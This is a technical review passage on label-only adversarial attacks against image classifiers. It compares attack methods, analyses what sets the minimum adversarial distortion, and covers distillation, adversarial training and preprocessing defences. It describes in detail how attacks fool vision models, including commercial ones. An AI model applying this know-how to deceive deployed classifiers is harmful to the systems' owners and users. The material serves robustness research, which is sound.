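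Every attack also has to return to the boundary at the end. If the original lies a distance d from a flat boundary and the adversarial picture lies a distance h beyond it, moving the picture straight towards the original until it reaches the boundary removes a fraction h/(d + h) of the distortion. Staying away from the boundary can therefore save queries during the search, but it cannot reduce the lowest distortion an attack can reach. The Triangle Attack's main evidence is its success rate within 1,000 queries, which supports the claim about speed but doesn't show what distortion long runs reach.

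### Success rates at a fixed L∞ limit

Several recent attacks that aim for a high success rate at a fixed L∞ limit build on RayS, which searches only directions that raise or lower each pixel value by the same amount. RayS reverses the signs of these changes in large blocks of the image, keeps a reversal if it shortens the distance to the decision boundary, and then moves on to smaller blocks.

This suits the L∞ measure but not necessarily L2. On a flat boundary where the entries of the normal follow a bell curve, the best such change has an L2 distortion about 25 per cent above d. A higher success rate under an L∞ limit is therefore not evidence of a lower L2 floor.

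*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) saves queries by comparing two directions without measuring either boundary distance exactly. The attack tests both directions at the same distance. If only one of the resulting images is adversarial, the attack keeps that direction. If both are adversarial, it tries a shorter distance, and if neither is, it tries a longer one, up to the best distance found so far. A version that chooses the test distance from the typical spread of boundary distances needs four queries per comparison on average, whereas locating one boundary to within 0.001 by binary search takes about ten.

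This supports the Triangle Attack paper's point that early precision is often wasteful. It also means that ADBA can record a distance larger than the true boundary distance in its chosen direction. More importantly, ADBA stops as soon as it gets below the permitted distortion, so its successful runs show how quickly it reaches that threshold but not the lowest distortion it could achieve.

DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues (a different team from the low-rank study), improves the starting pattern of signs and the choice of blocks. It chooses the pattern from the frequencies in the original picture, without any queries. It then reverses regions that follow this pattern instead of equal blocks, because an equal block may contain some signs that should change and others that should not. Liu and colleagues emphasise the gains at low query budgets, where a better start matters most.

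They also prove that RayS-type searches can, with enough queries, approach the result of the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the signs of the gradient at the original picture. That step gives the minimum L∞ distortion if the boundary is flat and no pixel value reaches its limit. If the boundary is curved, a closer adversarial picture may exist, so a search that matches this method may not reach d.

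GuidedRay also focuses on the start of the search. For a targeted attack, it makes varied copies of a picture from the target class by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise. It tests the direction given by each copy with one query, then uses the RayS block search to refine the first direction that works. Yuan and colleagues compared GuidedRay with five other attacks on 1,000 pictures per dataset. The table shows the percentage of runs that got below the L∞ limit for some of the attacks. BounceAttack, from 2024, estimates the normal from labels, as HopSkipJumpAttack does. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-50 and the ImageNet network is a DenseNet-121.

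| Data, goal and L∞ limit | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 3.5 | 8.7 | 31.8 | 51.8 |
| | Bounce | 3.7 | 10.8 | 41.5 | 69.5 |
| | RayS | 5.2 | 14.1 | 32.3 | 38.9 |
| | GuidedRay | 14.4 | 31.3 | 69.5 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, 0.01 | RayS | 10.7 | 23.0 | 42.7 | 54.1 |
| | GuidedRay | 16.9 | 28.5 | 47.4 | 56.6 |
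| ImageNet, targeted, 0.2 | HopSkipJump | 15.0 | 18.3 | 25.5 | 35.5 |
| | GuidedRay | 17.1 | 24.6 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 10.3 | 12.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| | RayS | 47.9 | 67.6 | 88.4 | 93.4 |
| | GuidedRay | 46.7 | 67.6 | 88.0 | 93.9 |

In the untargeted tests, GuidedRay at best reaches a similar result with fewer queries. Its lead over RayS on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 6.2 percentage points after 500 queries to 2.5 after 5,000, and on ImageNet the two perform almost identically.

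Its lead in targeted attacks is much larger and comes mainly from finding a usable direction. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the block search with random reversals but kept the new start, 69.5 per cent of targeted CIFAR-10 runs had succeeded after 5,000 queries. This version kept nearly three quarters of the gain over RayS.

The starting point limits GuidedRay even more on ImageNet. With one picture of the target class, it found a usable direction within 10,000 queries in only 42 per cent of runs, and 40.2 per cent of runs met the distortion limit within 5,000 queries. With ten target pictures, these figures rose to 75 and 71 per cent. Most failures therefore seem to happen before refinement begins, so they do not show whether distortion has a floor. The distortion limit of 0.2 is also generous, since it lets every pixel value change by up to 51 of the 255 brightness steps.

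The targeted CIFAR-10 comparison ends too early to show which attack would do better with more queries. Between 3,000 and 5,000 queries, BounceAttack gained 28 percentage points and GuidedRay gained 11.5. If those rates continued, BounceAttack would catch up with GuidedRay before 7,000 queries, although both must slow as they approach 100 per cent. Yuan and colleagues had records up to 10,000 queries, but their main comparison stops at 5,000.

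## Which properties of the target model set the floor?

For a given image, the minimum adversarial distance d depends mainly on how far the model's score for the original class exceeds its scores for other classes, and on how fast that gap shrinks as the image changes. A high distortion floor doesn't prove that d is high, because some models also make the search harder.

### Logit gap divided by sensitivity

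The logit gap G_c is the original class's logit minus the logit of a rival class c. Every gap is positive at the original picture, and the label changes when any gap falls below zero. The gradient ∇G_c lists how fast the gap changes with each pixel value. Its length, L_c, is the model's sensitivity for that rival.

A small alteration v changes the gap to about

G_c + ∇G_c · v.

Of all alterations of length s, the one that points directly against the gradient lowers the gap most, by s · L_c. The gap then reaches zero at s = G_c/L_c. An untargeted attack needs only one rival to win, so

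d ≈ the smallest value of G_c/L_c over all rival classes.

Suppose two models both label a photograph "tiger cat", with "bus" as the only rival. The first has a gap of 8 and a sensitivity of 40, so its d is about 8/40, or 0.2. The second has a gap of 3 and a sensitivity of 3, so its d is about 1.0. The softmax gives "tiger cat" a probability of 99.97 per cent in the first model and 95 per cent in the second. The second model is less confident but harder to attack, because its gap shrinks much more slowly as the image changes.

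The sensitivity can reach 40 even if no single pixel has much effect. If all 150,528 values contributed equally, taking one of them from black to full brightness would change the gap by only 0.1. The best alteration of length 0.2 would change each value by about an eighth of a brightness level, and together these small changes would shift the gap by 8. Random noise of the same length would typically change the gap by about 0.02, because most of its effects cancel.

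The class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose "lynx" scores 2 below "tiger cat" with a sensitivity of 4, and "bus" scores 6 below with a sensitivity of 20. The boundary with "lynx" is then about 0.5 away and the boundary with "bus" about 0.3 away, so the model classifies the nearest adversarial picture as "bus".

Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes every gap and every sensitivity ten times as large but leaves d and all the labels unchanged. Given the same random numbers, the Boundary Attack would follow the same path. A large gap or a low sensitivity alone therefore doesn't show that a model is robust.

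Real attacks give the estimate some support. Brendel and colleagues describe DeepFool as treating the network as linear, calculating the distance to each rival class's boundary, stepping towards the nearest one and repeating. On their five networks, the Boundary Attack's median L2 distortion ranged from about 9 per cent below DeepFool's to 24 per cent above it. DeepFool, which follows the ratio of gap to sensitivity, and the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, therefore ended at similar distances.

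The fast gradient sign method calculates the gradient only once, and its median distortion was 1.9 to 3.9 times the Boundary Attack's. Using only the signs of the gradient accounts for some of that excess. Much of the rest probably arises because the gradient changes between the original input and the boundary, which a single calculation doesn't capture.

### Where curvature breaks the estimate

The estimate assumes that the sensitivity stays constant up to the boundary. Suppose the gap is 8 and the sensitivity is 40 at the original but falls by 80 per unit of distance along the line. The gap then closes at a distance of 0.28 instead of 0.2. If the sensitivity rises at the same rate, the gap closes at 0.17. If it falls by more than 100 per unit, the gap never closes on that line, and the nearest adversarial picture must lie in another direction.

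The estimate can also fail when the boundary is flat. Cubing the gap G doesn't change its sign anywhere, so every label and the true d stay the same. But a gap of 8 with a sensitivity of 40 becomes a gap of 512 with a sensitivity of 7,680, and the estimate drops from 0.2 to 0.067.

A function that levels off has the opposite effect. Suppose the model outputs tanh(G), which stays close to 1 once G is large. At G = 8, the sensitivity falls from 40 to about 0.00002, and the estimate rises to more than 50,000. The estimate is meaningless, because two valid photographs of this size can't be more than 388 apart. The true distance is still 0.2. This is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which the gradient becomes useless to an attacker even though the boundary has not moved.

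These changes to the scores preserve the labels, so they do not affect a decision-based attack. The attack depends on the position and shape of the decision boundary.

### How a limit on sensitivity guarantees a floor

The estimate becomes a guarantee if it uses the largest sensitivity anywhere near the original instead of the sensitivity at the original. Suppose that the sensitivity for rival c never exceeds K_c within a distance R. Moving a distance s can then lower the gap by at most K_c · s, so no picture closer than G_c/K_c can have a higher score for c than for the original class. Taking the weakest rival gives

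d ≥ the smallest value of G_c/K_c,

as long as that value is no larger than R. With a gap of 8 and a maximum sensitivity of 80, no adversarial picture exists within 0.1 of the original. This holds for every attack and any number of queries.

A simple way to find such a limit for a layered network starts by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. ReLU units never increase that distance, so only the layers between them count. If four layers can each stretch distances by at most 4, the logits can move at most 256 times as far as the input. The gap is a difference between two logits, so it can change up to √2 times as fast as that, which limits the sensitivity to about 362. With a gap of 8, d must then be at least 0.022, but its true value may be much larger, such as 0.2, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely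 the direction that the next layer stretches most.

A bound on how fast the gradient changes can give a tighter result. Suppose there is one rival class, the gap is 8, the sensitivity at the original is 40, and the gradient changes by at most 80 per unit of distance. Then d must lie between 0.17 and 0.28, if the pixel limits don't block the shortest route. If the gradient changes by at most 40 per unit, the range narrows to between 0.18 and 0.23. Lower curvature raises the guaranteed floor even with the same gap and sensitivity at the original. The limit based on K_c applies directly to ReLU networks, but this calculation doesn't, because their gradients jump where a unit switches on or off.

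A decision-based attacker can't calculate either guarantee, because both require the logits. The model's owner has the logits and can use them to work out how much of the measured distortion is guaranteed.

### Measured curvature in ordinary and robust networks

Most research on curvature examines the scores or the training loss, because their second derivatives are fairly easy to compute. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, instead estimates the curvature of the decision boundary from labels alone. The method builds on CGBA, the attack that searches along a semicircle in a plane:

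1. CGBA finds a new boundary point in the plane that contains the original, the current boundary point and an estimate of the normal.
2. The method considers all the circles that pass through both boundary points and bulge towards the original. Each circle has one point closest to the original, and together these points form a curve.
3. A binary search along that curve finds where the label changes. The result identifies one circle, and the curvature of that circle is the estimate.

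The calculation measures length in units of r, the current distance to the original, so it gives the curvature multiplied by r. A value of 0.5 means that the fitted circle's radius is 2r, so the boundary is fairly flat. A value of 25 means that the radius is r/25, so the adversarial side is narrow and points towards the original.

The table shows results for targeted attacks. It also lists robust accuracy, the percentage of pictures that a model still labels correctly under a standard set of attacks. The curvature values are converted from the logarithms that Sun reports. The CIFAR-10 networks all have the same WideResNet design, and the ImageNet networks are all versions of ResNet-50.

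| Data and training | Robust accuracy | Curvature times distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10, robust in L∞ | 54.9 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, robust in L∞ | 57.1 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, robust in L∞ | 59.6 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, robust in L∞ | 67.7 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, robust in L2 | 66.4 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, robust in L2 | 78.8 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, robust in L2 | 83.7 | 0.04 |
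| ImageNet, ordinary | 0 | 26 |
| ImageNet, robust in L∞ | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet, robust in L∞ | 29.2 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, robust in L∞ | 35.0 | 1.2 |

The curvature figures come from boundary points at L2 distances of 1 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and 30 to 40 on ImageNet. At these distances, every robust network has a flatter boundary than the ordinary network for the same data. Sun also concludes that the more robust a network is, the flatter its boundary, but the table supports this only loosely. Of the four L∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks, the least robust has the second-flattest boundary. On ImageNet, the network with 29.2 per cent robust accuracy has a more curved boundary than the one with 26.2 per cent.

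Comparing networks at the same distance can also exaggerate the difference. A distortion of 1 to 2 is many times d for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network but may be close to d for a robust one. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's value falls to 0.19 at distances below 1, similar to the values for four of the robust networks in the table. The difference persists on ImageNet, where the ordinary network's value is still about 9 at distances below 10.

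The method also has a sizeable measurement error. In a CIFAR-10 test, the estimated normal was about 38 to 48 degrees away from the normal within the search plane. Increasing the queries for the initial estimate from 10 to 40 lowered the average measured curvature by about a quarter. The circles also describe only one of very many planes.

Curvature also depends on whether the attack is targeted, and on ImageNet this matters even more than robust training does. On the ordinary ImageNet network, at distances of 30 to 40, the curvature value is 26 for targeted attacks and 0.4 for untargeted ones. The difference is smaller on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where the values at distances of 1 to 2 are 0.53 and 0.17. The flat-boundary model is therefore more plausible for untargeted attacks. The sharper curvature for targeted attacks is also consistent with the evidence that they stop early more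 often, although a test in a single plane can't establish the cause.

This does not prove that a flat boundary makes a network robust, because robust training can lower both sensitivity and curvature, and Sun did not measure logit gaps or sensitivities. Sun also warns against using curvature as a direct measure of how fast an attack converges or how often it succeeds.

### Three ImageNet networks compared

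The 2017 results show how much the final distortion can differ between ordinary networks. Brendel and colleagues ran the untargeted Boundary Attack on three pre-trained ImageNet networks and reported the median squared error per value, s. Converting s to L2 distance requires the input size. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 normally take 224 by 224 pixel images, but the standard input for Inception-v3 is 299 by 299, or 268,203 values. The paper does not state the input size used for Inception-v3, so the table converts that network's result at both sizes.

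| Network | Median s | L2 with 224-pixel input | L2 with 299-pixel input |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.209 | |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.123 | |
| Inception-v3 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.099 | 0.132 |

Inception-v3 is the easiest network to attack by mean squared error, but slightly harder than ResNet-50 by L2 distance with a 299-pixel input. Mean squared error better reflects how visible the change is at each pixel, while L2 distance is what the Boundary Attack reduces. The L2 distances of 0.123 for ResNet-50 and 0.132 for Inception-v3 are too close to rank the two networks with confidence, since the paper reports only medians and the attack may have ended above d.

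VGG-19 ranks highest on both measures, with an L2 distortion 1.7 times that of ResNet-50. Most of this difference probably comes from a difference in d. DeepFool reached lower distortions on both networks, but its median on VGG-19 was still 1.6 times its median on ResNet-50. It is unclear whether VGG-19 has larger logit gaps or lower sensitivity, because the study reported neither.

### Architecture and the number of classes

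Chen and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet on the same pictures, so the effect of architecture is easier to isolate. The table shows the median L2 distortion that HopSkipJumpAttack reached after 20,000 queries.

| Data and goal | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.21 | 0.19 |
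| CIFAR-100, targeted | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The two architectures give similar results. Chen and colleagues conclude that network structure has little influence on decision-based attacks when the training method and data stay the same. DenseNet's distortion is a third higher for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-100, but the distances are so small that the difference is only 0.02.

Changing the dataset has a larger effect. Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes instead of 10, lowers the untargeted distortion by a third or more and raises the targeted distortion by more than a third. The estimate for d could explain this difference. An untargeted attack can use whichever rival class has the smallest ratio of gap to sensitivity, and the smallest of 99 ratios is likely to be lower than the smallest of 9. A targeted attack has to reach one randomly chosen class,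 so additional classes give it no such choice. Harder classification tasks may also leave smaller gaps, and some of the targeted CIFAR-100 runs may not have finished.

Vision transformers do not appear to have a higher floor than convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture. In the 2026 low-rank study by Liu and colleagues, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a lower distortion on the transformer than on the convolutional network EfficientNet, both with and without learned directions. But the results without learned directions were above d, so the difference may partly reflect how fast each run progressed.

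### Commercial models from Clarifai

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's online models. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The models returned confidence scores with the names they identified, but the researchers gave the Boundary Attack only the name with the highest score. They used selected pictures, cropped and resized to 100 by 100 pixels, and counted an attack as successful if the model returned a different name or none.

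For some pictures, including the Shell and SAP logos, the mean squared error fell to about 10⁻⁷, as on the ImageNet networks, but for most it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². With 30,000 values per picture, these errors correspond to L2 distortions of about 0.05 and between 5.5 and 17, respectively. An error of 10⁻² corresponds to a typical change of 25 brightness levels per value, which agrees with the slight noise that the researchers noticed in some pictures. That noise also confirms that they measured the error on a scale from 0 to 1, because on a scale from 0 to 255 the same error would be a tenth of one brightness level, too small to see.

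Brendel and colleagues concluded that the Clarifai models were harder to attack than networks such as VGG-19. This fairly describes their runs, but it doesn't show that the Clarifai models had a larger d, because short runs on an ordinary network give similar errors. When Chen and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on a 50-layer ResNet, the median distortion after 5,000 queries was equivalent to a mean squared error of 6.8 × 10⁻³ and was still far from its final level. Brendel and colleagues do not say how many queries they sent to Clarifai, so the high errors may come from runs that stopped too soon. The service may also have resized or compressed the pictures, which could have removed small changes before the pictures reached the model.

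### Defensive distillation and masked gradients

Defensive distillation is a training method that once seemed to protect networks almost completely. It adds a temperature T to the softmax, which divides every logit by T before turning the logits into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The method has three steps:

1. Train a teacher network at a high temperature.
2. Train another network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.
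3. Use the new network with the temperature set back to 1.

The last step makes the inputs to the softmax T times as large. With two classes, the gradient of the usual training loss is the gradient of the logit gap multiplied by the rival class's probability, with the sign reversed. For a gap of 8 and a sensitivity of 40, that gradient has a length of about 0.013. If T is 20, the gap becomes 160 and the sensitivity 800, but the rival's probability drops to about 10⁻⁷⁰, and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the resulting gradient to zero. An attack that uses the loss gradient then has no direction to follow, even though the ratio of gap to sensitivity is still 0.2.

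Brendel and colleagues recount that distillation cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Attacks that used the logits instead of the loss brought it back to almost 100 per cent. To test whether an attack could succeed without any gradients, the researchers ran the Boundary Attack on ordinary and distilled networks of the same design. The fast gradient sign method failed completely on the distilled networks, while the Boundary Attack gave these results:

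| Data | Ordinary, median s | Distilled, median s | Ordinary, L2 | Distilled, L2 | Increase in L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.68 | 1.81 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 0.20 | 52% |

They describe the distortions for the distilled and undistilled networks as "fairly similar" and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. This is reasonable for the digits, but the 52 per cent increase on CIFAR-10 is substantial, and not much smaller than the 70 per cent by which VGG-19's distortion exceeded ResNet-50's. Even allowing for rounding in the published numbers, the CIFAR-10 increase is at least 48 per cent.

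A distortion of 0.20 is still tiny, however, so the gradient-based attack's failure made the network look far more robust than it was. The effect of distillation on d is less certain. Distillation may have raised d, because training a new network can change the ratio of gap to sensitivity, even though rescaling the logits cannot. But the increase could also come from chance differences between two training runs, or from the Boundary Attack ending further above d on the distilled network.

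Later tests support the idea that masking alone hardly slows label-only attacks. On a distilled digit network, Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 86 per cent of images with 1,000 queries and 99 per cent with 50,000, at an L∞ limit of 0.3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it performed about as well as the Carlini and Wagner attack, which had full access to the network. On CIFAR-10, Vo and colleagues found that HopSkipJumpAttack, Sign-OPT and RamBoAttack performed similarly on a distilled network, and that RamBoAttack outperformed the Boundary Attack. Comparing these attacks on the networks from 2017 would show how much of the 52 per cent increase is due to d.

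### Why adversarial training raises d

For each training picture, adversarial training uses gradients to search for the alteration within a distance ρ that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the network to give the altered picture its correct label.

In the linear estimate, the worst alteration of length ρ lowers the gap by ρ · L_c. The network labels the altered picture correctly only if

G_c − ρ · L_c > 0, which means G_c/L_c > ρ,

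for every rival class. Training on such pictures therefore pushes the ratio that sets d above ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the invented model with a gap of 8 and a sensitivity of 40 would end with a gap of −12 and fail. The model with a gap of 3 and a sensitivity of 3 would keep a gap of 1.5. Making all the logits larger can't turn a failure into a success, since it increases the gap and the possible loss equally. The network has to become less sensitive relative to its gaps.

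Many training procedures use an L∞ limit instead. The worst perturbation then changes every value by ρ, and the gap falls by ρ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Training reduces that sum, which usually also reduces the gradient's L2 length. But an L∞ limit guarantees little about L2 distance. If no adversarial image exists within an L∞ distance of 4/255, the L2 distance to the nearest one is only guaranteed to be at least 4/255, or about 0.016, and any larger value has to be established by measurement.

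Adversarial training produced a real improvement in early decision-based experiments. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack on an adversarially trained digit network with 50,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 11.0 per cent of images at an L∞ limit of 0.3, compared with 99 per cent for the distilled network. An iterative gradient attack with full access to the adversarially trained network succeeded on 7.4 per cent. HopSkipJumpAttack doesn't use the network's gradients and still failed on most images, so gradient masking can't be the main reason for the high robustness. Carlini and colleagues confirmed with exact calculations on a very small network that adversarial training can raise d itself.

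Vo and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with budgets of 5,000 to 50,000 queries. RamBoAttack did about as well as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack, and better than the Boundary Attack and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Testing with only the Boundary Attack or only the Carlini and Wagner attack would therefore have overstated this network's robustness, even though the Carlini and Wagner attack has access to the network's gradients.

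RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, allows a rough estimate of how much adversarial training raises L2 distortion, for which these experiments give no simple figure. Its L2 tests on CIFAR-10 allow changes of up to 0.5. The weakest of the three L2-robust networks that Sun examined still labelled 66 per cent of pictures correctly under these attacks, so the median distance to the nearest known adversarial picture is above 0.5. The Boundary Attack's median on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of 2017 was 0.13. Adversarial training thus seems to make the L2 distance at least 3.8 times as large on CIFAR-10, although this compares networks of different designs.

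The higher distance can come with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. In Sun's comparison, the ordinary ImageNet network labelled 76.5 per cent of them correctly, while the robust versions labelled 55.6 to 64.0 per cent correctly. But on CIFAR-10, the most robust network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, at 95.2 per cent against 94.8.

### A larger distance or a harder search?

An increase in d and a harder search can affect the distortion curve differently. On flat boundaries, the attack's distortions on two networks with the same input size stay in a constant ratio if both runs start far away. If the ratio changes as the attack makes more queries, at least part of the difference between the networks comes from the search.

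Running another attack on the same model is a more direct test, because the minimum distance d doesn't depend on the attack. Chen and colleagues attacked a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on a label, which has no gradients to follow. Its inputs were handwritten digits in pure black and white. HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median L2 distortion of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. Anyone who used only the Boundary Attack would have greatly overestimated d.

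The same problem affects tests of more recent robust models. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested attacks without full access to the target on nine robust ImageNet models, including transformers, at an L∞ limit of 4/255. Its only decision-based attack, SignFlip, repeatedly shrinks the alteration and reverses the signs of randomly chosen entries. SignFlip had 1,000 queries per picture. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes methods with full access to the model, provides a reference. The table shows the percentage of pictures on which each succeeded.

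| Model | Type | Training | AutoAttack | SignFlip | SignFlip successes per 100 AutoAttack successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | standard adversarial | 50.5 | 4.6 | 9 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | standard adversarial | 43.8 | 4.3 | 10 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | convolutional | standard adversarial | 42.9 | 3.8 | 9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | extended adversarial | 28.0 | 1.6 | 6 |
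| Swin-B | transformer | extended adversarial | 27.1 | 1.3 | 5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | extended adversarial | 26.0 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Swin-L | transformer | extended adversarial | 26.0 | 1.7 | 6 |

Extended adversarial training adds large-scale pre-training, heavy changes to the training images and weight averaging. Models trained this way resisted both attacks better than models with standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness against attackers with full access to the model predicts robustness against attackers without it. AutoAttack had a lower success rate on these models, which shows that the improvement extends beyond attacks with limited information.

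For these models, the training method mattered far more than the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network, which made little difference once the training was the same. SignFlip did slightly better on ConvNeXt-B than on Swin-B, but slightly worse on ConvNeXt-L than on Swin-L. Convolutional networks and transformers of similar size were also almost equally vulnerable to AutoAttack.

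SignFlip's low success rates do not measure d, however. On Swin-L it succeeded on 1.7 per cent of pictures, while AutoAttack found adversarial examples within the same limit for 26.0 per cent, so SignFlip missed a close enough adversarial example for roughly 24 per cent of the pictures. It also succeeded on fewer than 40 per cent of pictures against an ordinary ResNet-50, although the ordinary ResNet-50 in Sun's comparison had a robust accuracy of zero. A budget of 1,000 queries was therefore too small for SignFlip to succeed on most of the vulnerable pictures, even without a defence.

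The last column of the table suggests that extended adversarial training may also make vulnerable pictures harder to find. SignFlip found 9 or 10 successes for every 100 that AutoAttack found on models with standard adversarial training, but only 5 or 6 on models with extended training. The boundary may have a more difficult shape, or the remaining adversarial pictures may lie only just inside the L∞ limit. In the second case, SignFlip has to come much closer to the minimum distance before a run counts as a success, which takes more queries.

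Djilani and colleagues tried to rule out a shortage of queries by quadrupling the query budgets of two other attacks, BASES and TREMBA. Both attacks were still far less successful on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one. But they rely on substitute models, so their results are weak evidence about a label-only search. Djilani and colleagues also suggest that the extended training gives the boundary a different shape from a substitute model's. This can't explain SignFlip's results, because SignFlip doesn't use a substitute.

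Running label-only attacks for longer on the pictures that AutoAttack has already broken would separate the two explanations. AutoAttack provides an upper limit on d for each one. If HopSkipJumpAttack or the Boundary Attack reached that limit after 100,000 queries or more, SignFlip's failures would be mostly due to its small query budget. If runs from several starting points stopped improving well above that limit, the robust model's boundary would be harder to search as well as further away.

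## What happens when the model rounds its inputs or gives noisy answers?

The Boundary Attack's median distortion of 0.12 on ResNet-50 is too small to store in an ordinary image file if it is spread evenly over the photograph. It would change a typical colour value by only 0.08 brightness levels. Common formats store whole levels, so rounding erases every change smaller than half a level. If the changes follow a bell curve, probably none of the changes to the 150,528 values would be large enough to remain after rounding, so saving the picture would restore the original and its correct label. A system that accepts only stored images can therefore have a larger minimum adversarial distance d than the network inside it.

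### Searching in whole brightness levels

The increase can be small, because an attacker can concentrate the change in a few values. Changing 940 colour values by one level each gives an L2 distance of √940/255, or about 0.12, the same as before.

Whether 940 values are enough depends on how unevenly the network's sensitivity is spread over the picture. Suppose the boundary is flat, d is 0.12 without rounding, and the entries of the boundary's normal follow a bell curve. Changing the 940 most sensitive values by one level then moves the picture a quarter of the way to the boundary. Reaching it takes about 4,700 values, or 3 per cent of the total, and rounding slightly more than doubles d, to 0.27. The increase is smaller if a few values matter much more than the rest, or if d is larger without rounding. With d at 1.0, rounding increases it by only 9 per cent under the same assumptions.

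Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) point out in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that earlier decision-based attacks ignore this rounding and search over continuous values. They also use a search in whole levels. It starts from two pictures with different labels and halves the set of differing pixels until one pixel remains, then halves the difference in that pixel. After about 40 queries, the two pictures differ by one level in one pixel and still get different labels. Whole levels are fine enough to locate the boundary, although this search doesn't look for the boundary point nearest to the original.

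Rounding can also cause errors in an attack that submits continuous values. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the boundary's normal from test moves of length r/N. At a distortion of 1, such a move changes a typical colour value in a photograph by about four millionths of a level. Rounding erases that change unless the value is right at the threshold between rounding down and rounding up. The attack's binary search ends at a point where some value is at this threshold, because the label of a rounded picture can change only where a value rounds differently. The labels of the test moves then depend on that one value, and the estimated normal points along its axis. Longer test moves avoid this problem.

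Rounding can also make the attacker underestimate the distance. A value that moves by just over half a level rounds to the next level, so the system receives nearly twice the change the attacker made. In the example above, the attacker would calculate a distance of about 0.135, but the stored picture would be 0.27 from the original.

### Changes that never reach the network

Cropping, resizing and compression also map many different pictures to the same network input. An attack that doesn't account for these steps wastes queries and distortion on changes that cannot affect the label. For example, cropping a picture from 256 by 256 to 224 by 224 pixels discards 23 per cent of its values.

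Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-18, an ImageNet network, by comparing ordinary attacks with versions that account for the preprocessing. For cropping and resizing, the adapted version attacks the small picture directly, then calculates the smallest change to the large picture that produces the same result. For rounding and compression, it applies the preprocessing to its test moves before estimating the normal. The table shows mean L2 distortions for untargeted attacks, with the attack settings tuned in every case.

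| Preprocessing | Boundary Attack, ordinary | Boundary Attack, adapted | HopSkipJump, ordinary | HopSkipJump, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | | 3.6 | |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 21.2 | 4.7 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 25.7 | 5.8 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 32.7 | 7.4 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round to 16 levels (4 bits) | | | 9.7 | 3.1 |
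| JPEG compression, quality 60 | | | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The flat-boundary model explains the effects of cropping and nearest-pixel resizing well. The nearest adversarial picture has the same discarded values as the original, so d doesn't change. But those values still count towards N, and early in a run the distortion grows with √N. The model therefore predicts that distortion will be 14 per cent higher with the crop and 4.6 times as high with the resizing. In measurements, the Boundary Attack's distortion was 15 per cent higher than its adapted version's with the crop and 4.5 times as high with the resizing.

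Sitawarin and colleagues interpret the gap differently, concluding that knowing the preprocessing reveals closer adversarial examples that the ordinary attack would miss entirely. In a test with QEBA, a targeted attack that estimates the normal in a smaller space, distortion levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the ordinary version never caught up with the adapted one. However, the match with √N suggests that the ordinary attack might find these closer examples much later. After 10,000 queries, even the ideal Boundary Attack needs another 30,000 to halve its distortion, so a curve can look flat while it is still falling.

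Bilinear and bicubic resizing seem to raise d itself. Bilinear resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of four old ones. If the weights are equal, all four pixels must change as much as the average does, which doubles the L2 distance. If one pixel has all the weight, the distance stays the same. The adapted HopSkipJumpAttack's result, 1.7 times the distance without preprocessing, lies between these limits.

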